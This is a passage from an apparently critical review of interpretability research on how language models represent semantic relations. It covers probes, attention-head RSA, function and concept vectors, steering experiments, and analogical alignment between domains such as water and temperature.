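Cao and colleagues present their results as possible counter-evidence to the theory that word meanings can be learned purely from the contexts in which words occur. They argue that the models learn from text alone, yet the models' vectors separate some relations poorly, including synonymy, which the theory should explain best. Papadimitriou and Prince found that distances between word vectors match human similarity ratings fairly well. That finding does not show that the vectors distinguish synonymy from other relations, because antonyms and hypernyms can also lie close to a word.

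Low probe scores are weak evidence that the models failed to learn the relations. Cao and colleagues' main results come from the final layer, where Kendrick and colleagues found a sharp drop in relational structure in their noun-compound study. Llama's probe also has nearly 17 million weights per relation, so it could fit 137 antonym pairs without learning anything that applies to new words. FastText's probe needs only 90,000, which may partly explain why FastText did best on antonymy. Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well the models perform tasks that require knowledge of these relations.

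### The asymmetry between hypernymy and hyponymy

Probes work much better when the model processes both words together. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put word pairs into neutral prompts such as "The word A relates to B" and averaged all the token vectors. They used 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 random pairs, with no words shared between training and test data. In Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonymy, 84% for hyponymy, 75% for hypernymy and 74% for synonymy.

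The contrast with the results of Cao and colleagues is greatest for antonymy. Processing the words together probably helps, as it did with noun compounds, and choosing the best layer probably does too. Spelling may also help, since many antonyms, such as *able* and *unable*, differ only by a prefix. Changing the prompt lowered accuracy. When Diera and Scherp used a new sentence for the test, average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47%, and with just the two words it was 55%. The drop was smaller at the best layer.

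In the same study, average cosine similarities within and between groups of synonyms and antonyms were nearly all close to 1 in Llama and GPT-2. The averages therefore hardly differed between relations that the probes could detect. Like anisotropy in general, this does not rule out a positive RSA score.

To test direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in each pair and swapped the hypernymy and hyponymy labels. Llama's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on pairs that were originally hypernymy, and from 89% to 65% on pairs that were originally hyponymy. The two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, showed the same pattern. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. But reversing a hyponymy pair makes hypernymy the correct answer, so the larger drop could equally mean that the probe has trouble recognising hypernymy in those pairs. The result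 would be easier to interpret if the training and test sets each contained their word pairs in both orders.

Their second test used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. For each relation in Llama, the researchers selected the 256 features with the most influence on a probe. They added these features to random pairs to see whether the probe would detect the relation, then removed them from real pairs to see whether it would stop.

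| Relation (Llama) | Rise in detection after adding features | Share of pairs lost after removing features | Change in the probe's margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.35 |

The margin is the correct relation's score minus the highest score among the other three relations, in standardised units. Adding the features worked about equally well for hypernymy and hyponymy, but removing them reduced the margin five times as much for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp infer that Llama spreads hypernymy over many redundant features, so some remain when others are removed, whereas hyponymy depends on a small set. The share of pairs lost differs much less, 0.35 against 0.41, so the evidence comes mainly from the margins.

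Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect of the features the researchers selected. But the researchers selected features by their weight in the probe and then measured the effect on the same kind of probe, so some effect was almost guaranteed. As they point out, the test does not show that the features influence the text Llama produces. In the two smaller models the effects were weak or unstable.

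### Directions for parts and hierarchies

If a model had a general part-whole direction, the difference between its vectors for *wheel* and *car* would resemble the difference between its vectors for *petal* and *flower*. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for such a direction in Llama-2-7B's input and output word vectors, using about 1,000 part-whole pairs and a set of other pairs. According to Cao and colleagues' account, a consistent direction appeared only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals. From this result and tests of the model's answers, Proietti and Lenci conclude that language models have only partial, "quasi-semantic" knowledge of the part-whole relation.

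In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on domain in the middle layers of four newer models. They studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only links that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the results concern how models store hierarchies they have already learned.

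For each domain and level, they approximated the model's computation from a child's vector $s$ to its parent's vector $o$ as

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

To estimate $W$, they measured how small changes to the child's vector affect the parent's. They then ran the map backwards from each parent to find a direction such as "part of Japan", and assigned each child to the parent whose direction best matched its vector. They also tested the maps on new branches of the hierarchy, for example by training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

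In Llama-3.1-8B, this method identified the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics, 68% for locations and 93% for organisations. Averaging the vectors of each parent's children gave 29%, 41% and 35%. The directions also affected the model's predictions. With the prompt "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether *Germany* had become more likely than *France*. Such changes succeeded in 35% of cases for research topics and between 57% and 67% in the other domains. They worked much less well in Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested.

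The maps worked best when restricted to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. A map trained in one domain could often identify parents in another, but interventions based on it mostly failed there. The information a probe can extract across domains may therefore differ from what the model uses in each one. If a part-whole probe trained on cars also worked well on flowers, that would not show that the model uses one part-whole representation for both.

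Sakata and colleagues plotted the directions and found that they clustered by branch, such as Africa and Asia. Within each branch, the main differences often followed the level in the hierarchy. A 0/1 hypothesis based on level alone would probably score low here, because items at the same level but in different branches are far apart.

The researchers also compared the overall shapes of the domains with a topological method, which describes features such as clusters and loops without matching individual items. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. The researchers conclude that models organise different hierarchies in similar ways. But the hierarchical directions had passed through the learned maps, while the vectors for ordinary nouns came straight from the model, so the maps may account for some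 of the similarity.

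## Attention heads that group prompts by relation, and whether they cause behaviour

A hidden state sums the outputs of many attention heads, along with other terms, so relation type could dominate one head's output and still have little effect on the distances between hidden states. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) searched Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion) for heads that group prompts by relation, and tested whether the same heads cause the models' answers.

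### Crossing relation with format

The items in this study are whole prompts. Each prompt gives several examples of one relation and ends with a word whose partner is missing. The seven relations are antonymy (*hot* → *cold*), category (*apple* → *fruit*), cause (*rain* → *wet*), synonymy (*big* → *large*), translation (*house* → *maison*), past tense (*run* → *ran*) and plural (*cat* → *cats*). The study does not include part-whole relations.

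Every relation appears in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Open-ended prompts contain five examples, and multiple-choice prompts contain three. There are 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, or 1,050 in all.

For each head, the researchers took the output at the last token of every prompt and calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. They used two hypothesis matrices. The first contains 1 where two prompts share a relation, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise. The second contains 1 where both prompts are open-ended or both are multiple-choice, and 0 otherwise. These matrices contain predicted similarities, whereas earlier examples used predicted distances, but this does not affect the score. A head's relation score is the correlation between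 its similarities and the first matrix, and its format score is the correlation between its similarities and the second.

Each relation appears in every prompt format, so format is not confounded with relation in the way that word class can be among ConceptNet pairs. If four relations appeared only in open-ended prompts and the other three only in multiple-choice prompts, a head that responded only to question type would have a relation score of about 0.35, more than half the ceiling. In the actual design, about 55% of pairs share a question type whether or not they share a relation, so the same head would score almost exactly zero.

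*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when factors are not crossed. It examines a score that ranks attention heads by their supposed contribution to social bias. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ranking correlated at −0.95 with one based only on response length, and four further checks also pointed to length. But in the original data, biased responses were nearly always short and unbiased ones long. Alam added the missing combinations by using prompts that asked for long or short answers. Among the short-answer prompts, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. Across all the prompts, 64% of the variance depended on which prompt the model had received.

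The maximum relation score is about 0.60 with seven equally common relations, and the maximum format score is about 0.86. A raw score of 0.30 is therefore half the maximum for relation but about a third for format.

A positive relation score doesn't by itself show that a head groups prompts across formats, because the score also includes comparisons within one format. If a head formed 21 clusters, one for each combination of relation and format, and placed them without regard to relation, its score would average about 0.20. Scoring only pairs of prompts in different formats would remove the within-format comparisons.

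The 2026 paper does not specify whether the models were base or instruction-tuned. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1, mentions adapting one set of prompts for models without instruction tuning, which suggests that the earlier study used base models. In either case, the researchers did not train the models on relation labels.

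### Function vectors and the patching score

Given the examples *hot* → *cold* and *big* → *small*, a language model can answer *clean* with *dirty*. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. The sum of these heads' outputs is a function vector. Adding an antonym function vector while a model processes *fast* can make it answer *slow*, even without examples in the prompt.

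Activation patching identifies the heads. Opiełka and colleagues start with a clean prompt, such as *hot* → *cold*, *big* → *small*, *clean* → ?, and make a corrupted version in which the examples no longer share a relation, such as *house* → *cold*, *eagle* → *small*, *clean* → ?. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and replace one head's output with its average output on clean prompts. The head's effect is

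$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the corrupted prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output on clean prompts and $y$ is the correct answer, here *dirty*. The patching score is the average effect over all the corrupted prompts, including all three formats. Most heads score close to zero.

The researchers form a function vector by summing the outputs of the *K* heads with the highest patching scores. They form a *concept vector* in the same way from the *K* heads with the highest relation scores.

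### Two mostly different sets of heads

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for prompts with the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Format therefore still affected concept vectors, but they grouped mainly by relation. Across all four models, concept vectors had higher relation scores and lower format scores than function vectors.

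Function vectors do contain information about the relation. The researchers examined three heads that ranked in the top ten for patching in every format. The heads' outputs for multiple-choice prompts clustered by relation but were again nearly at right angles to their outputs for open-ended prompts. The format effect persisted when multiple-choice prompts required a word instead of a letter as the answer. The researchers say the function vectors seem to represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

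The next table shows how many heads appear in the top *K* of both rankings. The last column gives the number expected if the rankings were unrelated, which is $K^2$ divided by the number of heads in the model.

| Model | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 100 | Expected at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
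| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The heads that matter most for patching are not the ones that group prompts best by relation. But two unrelated rankings would also produce the zeros at *K* = 5, where the expected overlap is at most 0.03. At *K* = 100 the overlap is three to seven times what chance would produce, so heads that rank high on one measure are more likely than average to rank high on the other. The claim that the two sets are largely distinct holds for the top heads, but the table does not show two wholly separate mechanisms. Both kinds of head also occur in similar layers.

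Because patching within a single format might favour format-specific heads, the researchers also copied head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another, for all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads in each combination included between one and four of the function-vector heads, but none of the five main concept-vector heads. The result is clearest for the four combinations in which the corrupted prompt was open-ended, where the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 12 to 41 percentage points. When the corrupted prompt was multiple-choice, the largest effect was only 1 or 2 points, too small to rank the heads reliably.

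### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To test whether the vectors can change behaviour, the researchers wrote prompts that mix two relations. One prompt might contain three pairs of antonyms and two translations from English to French, followed by a new English word. Without steering, the models tend to translate it. The researchers then add the vector $v$ to the hidden state of the last token at one layer,

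$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

and measure how much the probability of the antonym rises. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength.

For the word *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to *sa*, the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to *sweet*. The table shows the largest increases, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors taken from each format.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
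|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | *sweet* +56, *fresh* +16 | *sweet* +49, *fresh* +8 |
| Open-ended, French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54, *fresh* +9 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35, *fresh* +12 |

The function vector from English prompts had the strongest effect in the format it came from. The vector from French prompts also produced antonyms, but in French. It favoured *su* and *dou*, which begin *sucré* and *doux*. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model open a bracket, as it would before giving the letter of an answer. The concept vectors favoured *sweet* in all three cases.

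The pattern was similar but less regular across other relations and models. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, but their effects varied less with the source format. The researchers also compared the full next-token probability distributions. These were more similar across source formats for concept vectors than for function vectors, especially for multiple-choice prompts.

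In another version, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* for *vivo*. This is good evidence that the vectors do not simply favour English words. They seem to strengthen the relation, with the language determined by the prompt.

These results leave some doubt about whether the concept vectors are specific to a relation. The mixed prompts already contain antonyms, so a vector that only discouraged translation would also raise the probability of *sweet*. Adding a synonym or category vector to the same prompts would test this. If *sweet* became as likely as it does with the antonym vector, the antonym vector would not be specific to antonymy.

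For each model, the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the *K* and $\alpha$ with the largest average effect across all formats. The *salty* example is therefore a case they had tuned the settings for. In their 2025 study, they chose the layer for adding concept vectors using only vectors from English open-ended prompts. Antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect in that study when they came from multiple-choice prompts. The later success with multiple-choice concept vectors may depend partly on tuning across all the formats.

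How well a vector steers a model also depends on the steering method. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) improved function vectors for instructions by choosing heads with a gradient-based method and by distributing the vector within the model instead of adding a single sum. A comparison that used only one steering method may therefore not show how well either kind of vector could work.

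Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that function vectors transfer well between more similar formats. Nadaf tested 12 tasks with eight phrasings each, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?", in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and took the vectors from whole hidden states rather than selected heads. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors produced the right answer 74% of the time both with their original phrasing and with the others. These results do not contradict those of Opiełka and colleagues, because none of the phrasings was multiple-choice and all named the task in some way.

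Nadaf also found that the cosine similarity between two function vectors barely predicts whether one will work in place of the other. Similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variance in transfer beyond what the task explained. The near right angles between function vectors from different formats are therefore weak evidence on their own that the vectors function differently, but the researchers also tested steering.

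### High scores for some relations but not others

The 2025 study used the same RSA method on fewer relations. For translation, antonymy and category, the best head had a relation score of 0.75, or 92% of the ceiling for three equally common relations. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

The grouping depended on the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B clustered by surface features, but with two they began to cluster by relation. The relation score and accuracy then rose together until there were five examples. The heads therefore seem to reflect a relation that the model infers from the prompt. In Gawin's experiment, by contrast, BERT received one isolated pair and no indication of which relation mattered.

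The same search found almost no grouping for two other relations, *previous* and *next*. Some prompts used familiar lists, as in *Monday* → *Tuesday* or *a* → *b*. Others asked for the letter or word before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence. No head scored above 0.16, and the highest possible score would be about 0.87 if the score covered only these two relations. Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the sequence questions correctly.

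Opiełka and colleagues link the missing grouping to poor generalisation. They tested *next* on puzzles in which *abc* becomes *abd* and the model has to change another string in the same way. Accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with a slightly scrambled one and zero with a more thoroughly scrambled one. These results fit their explanation, but the researchers used only 20 prompts per alphabet and did not test whether a shared representation would have improved performance.

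Differences in vocabulary may also explain the contrast. Prompts about *previous* and *next* use the same words in opposite orders, so only the relation distinguishes them. The other relations differ in the kinds of words they use. For example, translation prompts always involve two languages, and category prompts usually end in a general noun such as *fruit*. A head that responded to these differences would group the prompts by relation in every format. Crossing relation with format does not remove this confound, because each relation keeps its vocabulary when the format changes.

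Two of the seven relations in the 2026 study, antonym and synonym, allow a partial check on whether vocabulary explains the grouping, because their prompts can use the same first words, as in *big* → *small* and *big* → *large*. If the best heads also separated these two relations across formats, vocabulary would be a much less likely explanation. A separate score for each pair of relations would show whether they do. The overall score could be high just because heads easily separate other relations, such as past tenses and translations.

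The 2025 study acknowledges that *previous* and *next* might instead be hard features of the kind Lampinen and colleagues studied, which account for little variance, or that the model might represent them nonlinearly.

### Choosing the best of thousands of heads

The smaller Qwen and Llama models have 784 and 1,024 attention heads, and each of the larger models has 5,120. Choosing the highest-scoring heads and reporting their score on the same prompts exaggerates how well they would score on new prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. The comparison showing that concept vectors have higher relation scores than function vectors is partly circular, because the researchers chose the concept-vector heads for their relation scores.

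The 1,050 prompts fall into 21 groups, one for each combination of relation and format. Prompts within a group resemble each other in many ways, so they are not independent examples of the relation. An ordinary permutation test makes the problem look negligible because it shuffles the relation labels among prompts as if they were independent. Under that shuffling, even the best of 5,120 heads would score only about 0.01.

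Suppose every head formed a tight cluster for each of the 21 groups but placed the clusters at random. By a rough calculation, the average relation score would be 0.20, and the best of 5,120 heads would reach about 0.4, two thirds of the ceiling. For the nine groups that the 2025 study used for three relations, the same calculation gives a best score of about 0.7, close to the reported 0.75.

Real heads do not quite fit this assumption, under which an average head would have scored almost 0.3 for *previous* and *next*. The best real head scored no more than 0.16, so searching through thousands of heads does not guarantee a high score. The calculation does show why shuffling individual prompts is the wrong test. A suitable null would shuffle the relation labels of whole groups within each format and record the best head each time.

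A stronger solution is to choose the heads on one set of data and test them on another. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to relevant information, then measured the effect of disabling each of the top 32. It kept eight heads and tested them on 256 new prompts, where they had a much larger effect than control heads from the same layers.

For relation types, new prompts alone would not be enough, because they could contain the same confounds. A researcher could choose heads using the English and French prompts and score them on multiple-choice prompts, or choose them using four relations and score them on the other three. Steering already provides some independent evidence, since it uses new prompts and a different measure. Random heads from the same layers would be a useful control for steering, because their average outputs on antonym prompts might also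 favour antonyms. Alam found that results for random sets of heads can vary widely, so this control would need more than one set.

### Symbol-abstraction heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this kind of circularity by choosing heads with a causal test and then examining them with RSA. They gave Llama 3 70B short sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations between them. The third token repeats the first in an ABA sequence, such as *lamp fox lamp*, and the second in an ABB sequence, such as *fox lamp lamp*. After two examples of a rule, the model correctly completed a third sequence with new tokens 95% of the time.

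Both sequences above end in *lamp*, but the word has a different role in each. The researchers copied a head's output at that position from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other. If the output represents only the word, the answer should not change. If it represents the role, the model should switch to the other rule. They scored each head by

$$s = \bigl[f^*(y_2) - f^*(y_1)\bigr] - \bigl[f(y_2) - f(y_1)\bigr]$$

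where $f$ and $f^*$ are the model's scores for a possible next token before and after patching, $y_1$ is the correct answer to the original prompt and $y_2$ is the answer under the other rule.

From these and similar tests, Yang and colleagues propose a process with three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol-abstraction heads* represent each token by its role, which they work out from which tokens match.
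2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict the role of the next token.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has this role in the unfinished sequence.

The researchers then applied RSA to the ten heads with the highest causal scores at each stage. They varied role and token independently, using four prompts for each of 40 sets of tokens, and compared the similarities with one matrix for shared role and another for shared token. The symbol-abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly followed the role matrix, but they also retained some information about the token, so their representations were not fully abstract. The retrieval heads followed the token matrix. The researchers describe these matches without giving a correlation, so the results are hard to compare with other RSA scores.

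They also disabled heads in order of causal score, highest first, using prompts from outside the causal analysis. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had disabled nearly all the heads. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the task as well as able to change its outcome.

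This result can be reconciled with the finding that the best-grouped heads are not the causal ones, if function-vector heads represent relations in a way that depends on the format. Yang and colleagues found that a head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated at 0.82 with its score as a function-vector head, so the two are largely the same heads. All their sequences had the same format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function-vector heads also grouped prompts by relation within one format, and lost that grouping only when the format changed.

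The role of a token in an ABA sequence is also quite different from a relation such as part-whole or cause. Symbol-abstraction heads only need to detect whether tokens are identical, but recognising that a wheel is part of a car requires knowledge about wheels and cars.

### Whether the concept heads contribute to the answer

The patching test may miss some heads that a model uses, because it changes one head at a time and measures whether that head alone can help restore the answer. If a model needs a concept-vector head together with several others, restoring only that head might do nothing. Disabling the concept-vector heads in an ordinary prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with the heads they studied, would test whether the model needs them.

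Other results suggest that the heads' contribution is limited. Without examples in the prompt, function vectors in the 2025 study produced the right answer 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors did so 14% and 2% of the time. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one. They also sometimes matched the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong, so representing the relation correctly was not enough to produce a correct answer.

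Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Alternatively, they might belong to a backup mechanism that has little effect while the main one is working. Disabling heads could help distinguish these explanations. If concept-vector heads supply information to function-vector heads, disabling them should lower accuracy and disrupt the function vectors. If they are a backup, disabling them should matter mainly after the function-vector heads have also been disabled.

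The results show that a whole vector can score low even when some of its components score much higher. Gawin measured only BERT's [CLS] vector, which combines the outputs of many heads. A researcher could score each of the 144 heads in the standard version of BERT on half of the same ConceptNet pairs, then test the best heads on the other half, with no concepts shared between the halves.

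## Comparing the internal arrangement of distant domains

The tests on attention heads check whether items with the same relation have similar vectors. Cowley and colleagues ask whether two domains linked by an analogy, such as war and argument, have the same internal arrangement. Their comparison applies Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism to two parts of one model.

### From concepts to moves

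The method needs one vector per concept. To get the vector for *snow* from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used 72 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a bakery in the morning. A Gemini model wrote two replies to each prompt, one that featured snow and one that mentioned no form of water. The vector is the average of Gemma's hidden states over the snow replies minus the average over the other replies. The researchers also steered Gemma with this vector to check that it makes the model write about snow. For temperatures, they contrasted fixed sentences that state a reading with sentences that give no figure.

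A move is the difference between the vectors for two concepts in the same domain:

$$m_{ij} = v_j - v_i$$

The researchers measure the cosine distance between every pair of moves in one domain, do the same for the matching moves in the other, and calculate Spearman's rho between the two tables of distances. Because both tables contain measured distances, rho can reach 1, which it can't when one table is a 0/1 hypothesis.

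In an invented example, icy, warm and boiling water lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) in one plane. Their partners, 1 °C, 40 °C and 100 °C, have the same coordinates in a second plane at right angles to the first. These positions give the following distances between moves.

| Moves compared | Water | Celsius, right pairing | Celsius, 40 °C and 100 °C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| icy → warm and warm → boiling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
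| icy → warm and icy → boiling | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| warm → boiling and icy → boiling | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

When the moves are paired correctly, rho is 1, even though every water move is at right angles to its Celsius partner. The method can therefore detect that two domains have the same internal arrangement even when their moves point in different directions.

### Why random pairings score above zero

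Rho is also 1 in the last column, where the pairing is wrong, because the three distances still have the same order. Of the six ways to pair these concepts, three give a rho of 1 and three give 0.5, so a random pairing scores 0.75 on average.

The reason is that some moves share concepts. The moves icy → warm and warm → boiling meet head to tail, so they tend to point away from each other, while two moves with the same start or end tend to point in similar directions. If all the concepts were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 for head-to-tail moves, 0.5 for moves with a common start or end, and 0 for moves that share no concept. Both domains have this pattern however the researcher pairs their concepts.

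If a study uses every possible move among *n* concepts, the share of comparisons between moves that have a concept in common is 4/(*n* + 1). This share is 57% for 6 concepts and 31% for 12, so small domains produce especially high scores by chance.

Cowley and colleagues therefore build their permutation null by shuffling which concepts are partners and then rebuilding the moves, which preserves the overlap. Shuffling the moves themselves would destroy the overlap and make almost any two domains look aligned. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also compared differences between true partners with differences between shuffled partners, but it tested whether the differences were parallel.

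### Water and temperature

The main test uses 18 words and phrases for water, from *snow* and *ice* to *steam*, and matches each with a temperature. They form 49 moves from colder to warmer, which give 1,176 distances, one for each pair of moves. The results are from layer 10 of Gemma's 26.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average for random pairings | 0.31 | 0.30 |
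| 95th percentile for random pairings | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| p-value | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Average cosine between matching moves | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A random pairing gets about half the raw score, but none of 5,000 random pairings reached the Celsius score. Comparing the original vectors instead of moves gives a lower rho of 0.33 for Celsius, but random pairings average zero in that test, and the result is still significant. The overlap between moves therefore cannot explain the match.

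Matching moves are nearly at right angles, and there is no single "warmer" direction even within one domain. Two Celsius moves towards warmer temperatures have an average cosine of only 0.24, as would be expected if temperatures lie along a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2's vectors for the years of the twentieth century follow a winding curve in almost perfect order. They suggest that the bends let later layers read more functions of the year with simple linear operations. Cowley and colleagues' method also depends on curvature, because on a straight line all moves towards warmer temperatures would be parallel and every distance between them would be zero.

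Cowley and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 strongest features of each concept. *Boiling water* and 100 °C had none of these in common, so a search for shared features would have missed the connection.

### Metaphors and job roles

The next three tests each use a metaphor of the kind George Lakoff and Mark Johnson described in *Metaphors We Live By*. The vectors come from texts that use every word literally, so *attack* always means an armed assault, never a criticism. A fourth test compares five professions, each with the same six roles. The cosines below are from layer 10.

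| Domains | Partners | Examples | Cosine between matching moves | 95th percentile for random pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance is size | 9 | tiny–negligible, huge–important | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Argument is war | 11 | attack–criticise, surrender–concede | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ideas are food | 12 | digest–comprehend, stale–unoriginal | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Job roles (average of 10 comparisons) | 6 | doctor–lawyer, patient–client | 0.36 | 0.20 |

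For all three metaphors, the domains' arrangements matched significantly at each of the four layers tested. The cosines were small but above chance, so the domains also share a little direction. When the researchers compared the original vectors instead of the moves, only importance and size still matched. They conclude that the alignment is concentrated in the differences between concepts that the metaphor concerns.

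Only two of the ten pairs of professions, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, had significant scores, even though all ten raw scores were between 0.77 and 0.92, well above the 0.62 for temperature. Law and real estate scored 0.81, but 47% of random pairings scored at least as high. With only six roles, overlapping moves account for most of the score.

Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together. The average cosine between vectors from different professions is 0.70–0.78, compared with 0.37–0.64 between the two sides of a metaphor, so other similarities may obscure the analogy. The ten comparisons give this explanation little support. Law and teaching matched even though they are among the closest pairs, and law and dentistry did not match despite being further apart. The small number of roles alone may explain the weak result.

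### Other explanations for the match

The researchers paired the items by hand. A significant result shows that their pairing fits better than random ones, but not that it is the best available. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) uses a method that finds the pairing from the similarities alone. The result would be stronger if such a method matched *boiling water* with 100 °C.

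Partners may also share something simpler than the metaphor. In all 12 pairs for food and ideas, verbs are paired with verbs, nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives. If Gemma separates actions, things and qualities in both domains, the chosen pairing would score higher than random ones, which mix word classes. Shuffling partners only within a word class would test this, and 60,480 such pairings exist for food and ideas. Similarly, size and importance both run from low to high, so they might match any other ordered scale, such as price, equally well.

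Food and ideas also give the least robust result of the three. The researchers repeated each analysis without the concepts whose vectors steered worst. At layer 10, removing one pair, *swallow* and *accept*, made the result for food and ideas non-significant. The result for war and argument remained significant at that layer even after they removed half the pairs.

For temperature, the match is already present at layer 0, the first layer tested, where rho is 0.56 against an average of 0.34 for random pairings. This excess of 0.22 is about 70% of the excess at layer 10. Gemma has done very little processing by layer 0, so much of the arrangement may come from its vectors for individual words and digits.

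On the water side, those words come from Gemini. One of its replies about snow mentions winter and people's coats, and the average includes these words as well as *snow*. The arrangement of the water vectors may therefore partly reflect which words Gemini used together. For size and importance, Gemini's instructions included each word's neighbours on its own scale, which could have made the order clearer in both domains. Applying the same method to simple word counts from these replies would show how much of the match is already in the text.

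The temperature sentences differ only in the number, so Gemini cannot have shaped the temperature side of the comparison. But the model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits (*Gemma 2*, 2024), so numbers that share digits may have similar vectors whatever their size. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that language models judge the similarity of numbers by both numerical distance and the similarity of their digit strings. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), string overlap predicted the similarity of number embeddings better than numerical closeness did, and the gap was especially large in one of Google's Gemma-based models.

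The Fahrenheit results count against a simple version of this explanation. Converting −5 °C to 23 °F removes the minus sign, and converting 60 °C to 140 °F adds a digit, yet rho is the same in both units. Higher temperatures still tend to have longer numbers on both scales, so a control matrix for string similarity would be useful.

Many of the temperature vectors also steer poorly. At layer 10, only 40% of the Celsius vectors and 23% of the Fahrenheit ones scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the water words averaged above 1 at every layer. A vector that rarely makes the model mention a temperature may not represent that temperature well. But the Celsius result at layer 10 remained significant after the researchers removed the weakest 40% of the water–temperature pairs, so it does not depend on the worst vectors.

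### Larger models and the role of pretraining

Cowley and colleagues repeated the tests on two models with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the number of layers with a significant match.

| | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Celsius | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Temperature, Fahrenheit | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance is size | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
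| Argument is war | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The results therefore hold in more than one model family. But all three models processed the same texts with the same partners, so the replication cannot rule out that Gemini's writing or word class affected the results.

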